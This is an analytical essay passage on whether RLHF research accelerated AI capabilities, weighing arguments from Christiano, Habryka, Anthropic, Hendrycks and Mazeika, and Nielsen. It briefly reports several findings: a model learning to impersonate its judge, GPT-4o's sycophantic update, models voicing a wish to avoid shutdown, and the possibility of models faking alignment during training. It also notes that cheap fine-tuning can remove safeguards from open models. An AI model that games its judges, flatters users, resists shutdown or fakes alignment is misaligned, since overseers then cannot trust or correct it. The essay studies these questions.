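If companies hadn't made their models follow instructions well, people would have kept underestimating what the models could do, and the gap between what AI could do and what people used it for would have widened. Researchers call such a gap an overhang. Christiano argues that once people noticed it, spending would have risen quickly from a lower starting point, making progress faster and more abrupt. He would rather reach AI that transforms society when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, presumably because spending that is already high has less room to rise suddenly. He also expects most useful safety research to happen once researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of delaying AI progress.

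The LessWrong discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* includes a demanding test for this argument. Closing an overhang early is obviously good only if the overhang is extremely likely to close at some point anyway and closing it early doesn't speed up anything that comes afterwards. The second condition fails if an impressive demonstration persuades investors to spend more or gives researchers more time to build on the new capabilities.

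ChatGPT probably met the first condition but not the second. Christiano and Habryka both believed it had increased investment in AI. The release could still have been beneficial, but showing this with the overhang argument requires an estimate of how much the new investment sped up later progress.

### Does RLHF hide problems?

RLHF trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad to its judges. Critics worry that this will remove visible warning signs and leave problems that the judges can't see, so developers will feel safe and stop looking for deeper solutions.

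Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study the original behaviour. They can also use RLHF to create the problem on purpose, by training a model with weak judges and having stronger judges check the results. Researchers have since done this, for example in the debate experiment with Gemini, where a model learned to impersonate its judge. The researchers could measure the damage because they knew the correct answers.

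He also doubts that developers would look for deeper solutions if they didn't have RLHF, and thinks they would more likely use other quick fixes. This may well be true, but the risk of false confidence remains. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example, did well in standard evaluations before its release.

Some critics go further and argue that imitation is safer than RLHF. They say a model that predicts human text should behave roughly like the people who wrote it, whereas reinforcement learning may push it towards pursuing goals of its own. Christiano thinks this is probably false for models that are equally useful, but he is unsure and wants experiments. The evidence has sometimes been confusing. Critics cited a well-known post about models that repeatedly gave the same narrow answers as evidence of RLHF's effects, but the model was text-davinci-002, which hadn't been through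 reinforcement learning. Anthropic found that models trained with RLHF gave answers expressing a wish to avoid being shut down, but a commenter pointed out that large models without RLHF did much the same.

### Does it lower the standard for safety research?

If training on human judgements can't align very powerful AI, RLHF was a first step in the wrong direction. It may also have weakened agreement among safety researchers that such training is inadequate, and drawn people away from the harder problems. Christiano accepts that this would be "a pretty powerful argument" if the approach were hopeless, because most of the benefits he claims for RLHF would disappear.

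Christiano doesn't think anyone has shown that it is. Most of the difficulties that critics describe arise only once AI is more capable than people, and nobody knows how far beyond that point they become serious. Critics also expect powerful models to pretend to be aligned during training. He considers this plausible, but says existing arguments can't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%. People who disagree about these probabilities will disagree about whether early RLHF research was useful, even if they agree on how much it sped AI up.

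In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says it believes RLHF was safety research, in response to people who question whether it "really" was. The company divides its work into capabilities, which makes models better at any kind of task; alignment capabilities, which develops training methods for making models helpful, honest and harmless; and alignment science, which tests whether those methods work. It classes RLHF as alignment capabilities.

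Anthropic argues that RLHF research helped safety. It says that later methods such as Constitutional AI would not have been possible without RLHF, that more honest and controllable models can help with alignment research, and that developers have a reason to invest in alignment work if it makes models more valuable. The first reason is the strongest, since Constitutional AI reuses most of the RLHF pipeline. The last is the negative alignment tax argument, which depends on the same commercial value that worries Habryka. Anthropic sells models trained with these methods, so it has an interest in the answer.

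Anthropic says the value of research on training methods such as RLHF depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is fairly easy, better training methods may be the company's most important contribution. If it is nearly impossible, the world will need strong evidence of that to stop developing advanced AI. In that case, RLHF would have sped AI up without bringing anyone closer to a solution.

Anthropic's history shows that developing a method and releasing a product are separate decisions. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and began deploying Claude only after the gap with publicly available models had narrowed. Christiano praised this restraint and argued that critics should object to companies deliberately generating hype, not to safety research that makes a product viable. But the restraint lasted only about a year and couldn't prevent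 OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT.

### Should safety researchers avoid improving capabilities?

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to make AI safer than general progress alone would. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, they reject two common reasons for advancing capabilities. Some researchers say they need more capable systems to study long-term dangers, but Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such systems and that other people will improve capabilities anyway. Some teams say they must win the race because they have the best motives. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and suggest putting more resources into safety instead.

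Their reply to the first group concedes that a safety researcher who improves capabilities causes less harm than it first appears if others will improve them anyway. Christiano and Habryka were trying to estimate the size of that harm.

In an online exchange with a defender of the strict approach, Christiano objected to avoiding every capability gain. He compared a project that produces one unit of safety and no capabilities with one that produces ten units of safety and one of capabilities, for about the same effort. He would judge each by

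safety progress − X × acceleration

where X is the harm from one unit of acceleration. The first project scores 1 and the second scores 10 − X, so the second is better if X is less than 9. A researcher who insisted on zero capability gains would always choose the first.

The defender agreed that the balance matters but doubted that researchers could judge it fairly. Researchers have strong incentives to build more capable models and can easily find reasons why their own work is worth the risk. A simple rule against capability gains could therefore lead to better decisions than calculating the balance each time. The defender considered InstructGPT a good example of the danger, because it helped ChatGPT arrive much sooner and brought billions of dollars into AI.

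The two also disagreed about what counts as a capability. Christiano complained that people used the word for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term. The defender said commercial value wasn't the test, but included "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness" in a list of general capabilities. Most of InstructGPT's gains were capability by that standard, but under Christiano's definition of alignment, a model became better aligned when it started doing on request a task it could already do.

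Habryka's concern was that RLHF made models like GPT-4 much easier to sell. Measuring general ability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, wouldn't fully address this either. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average exam score, so by that measure it had almost no side effect on capabilities, but exam scores don't show how easy a model is to sell.

### What if alignment makes AI more dangerous?

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Nielsen (2025) argues that even if RLHF does exactly what its developers hoped, the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) remains, which is the power it would give to whoever uses it. A system with deep knowledge of biology, for example, could help someone design a cure or a pandemic. Keeping the system under human control wouldn't remove this danger, because some people would use it to cause harm.

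Nielsen thinks alignment research reduces some risks but also brings dangerous capabilities closer by making ASI easier to develop commercially. His example is RLHF. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media to accept. This played a crucial part in ChatGPT's success, which helped start an expensive race to build ASI. He expects the pattern to repeat as better alignment methods make more powerful systems acceptable to the public.

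Nielsen also does not expect the alignment to last. Armed forces and criminals can adapt the same techniques for their own purposes, and safeguards can be cheap to remove from models that anyone can download. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning made an open model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

Companies have a commercial reason to fund alignment, but much less reason to fund protection against the spread of dangerous technology. Nielsen therefore suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society, for example through better governance and defences. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made a catastrophe more likely, but says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

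Nielsen doesn't estimate how much RLHF sped up AI, so he can't show that it did more harm than good. His argument also depends on whether cheap and extremely destructive technologies can be discovered, which he admits is uncertain. But if they can, better alignment can't compensate for discovering them sooner unless it also helps to contain them. Christiano doesn't address this in his defence of RLHF, because he judges it mainly by whether it helps prevent AI systems from acting against people.

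*What just happened?*, a later reassessment from within the field, argues that the alignment community helped the three leading AGI companies push towards AGI "under the banner of safety". It calls the effect obvious even to outsiders, such as the writers Sebastian Mallaby and Karen Hao. But it says the plan to advance alignment faster than capabilities doesn't seem to have guided one part of the community, MIRI, whose researchers asked what they still couldn't solve if the problem were much simpler.

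This criticism covers far more than RLHF, and Christiano partly agrees with it. He thinks the stronger case against safety researchers is that some of them deliberately helped train large language models, above all GPT-3, expecting a big advance in capabilities. Anthropic supports part of this, saying that people who later founded the company showed that AI improves predictably with size and then led the effort to train GPT-3, partly because they wanted models that could engage with human values. If Christiano is right, safety researchers may have sped AI up considerably, but mostly by building large models rather than through RLHF.
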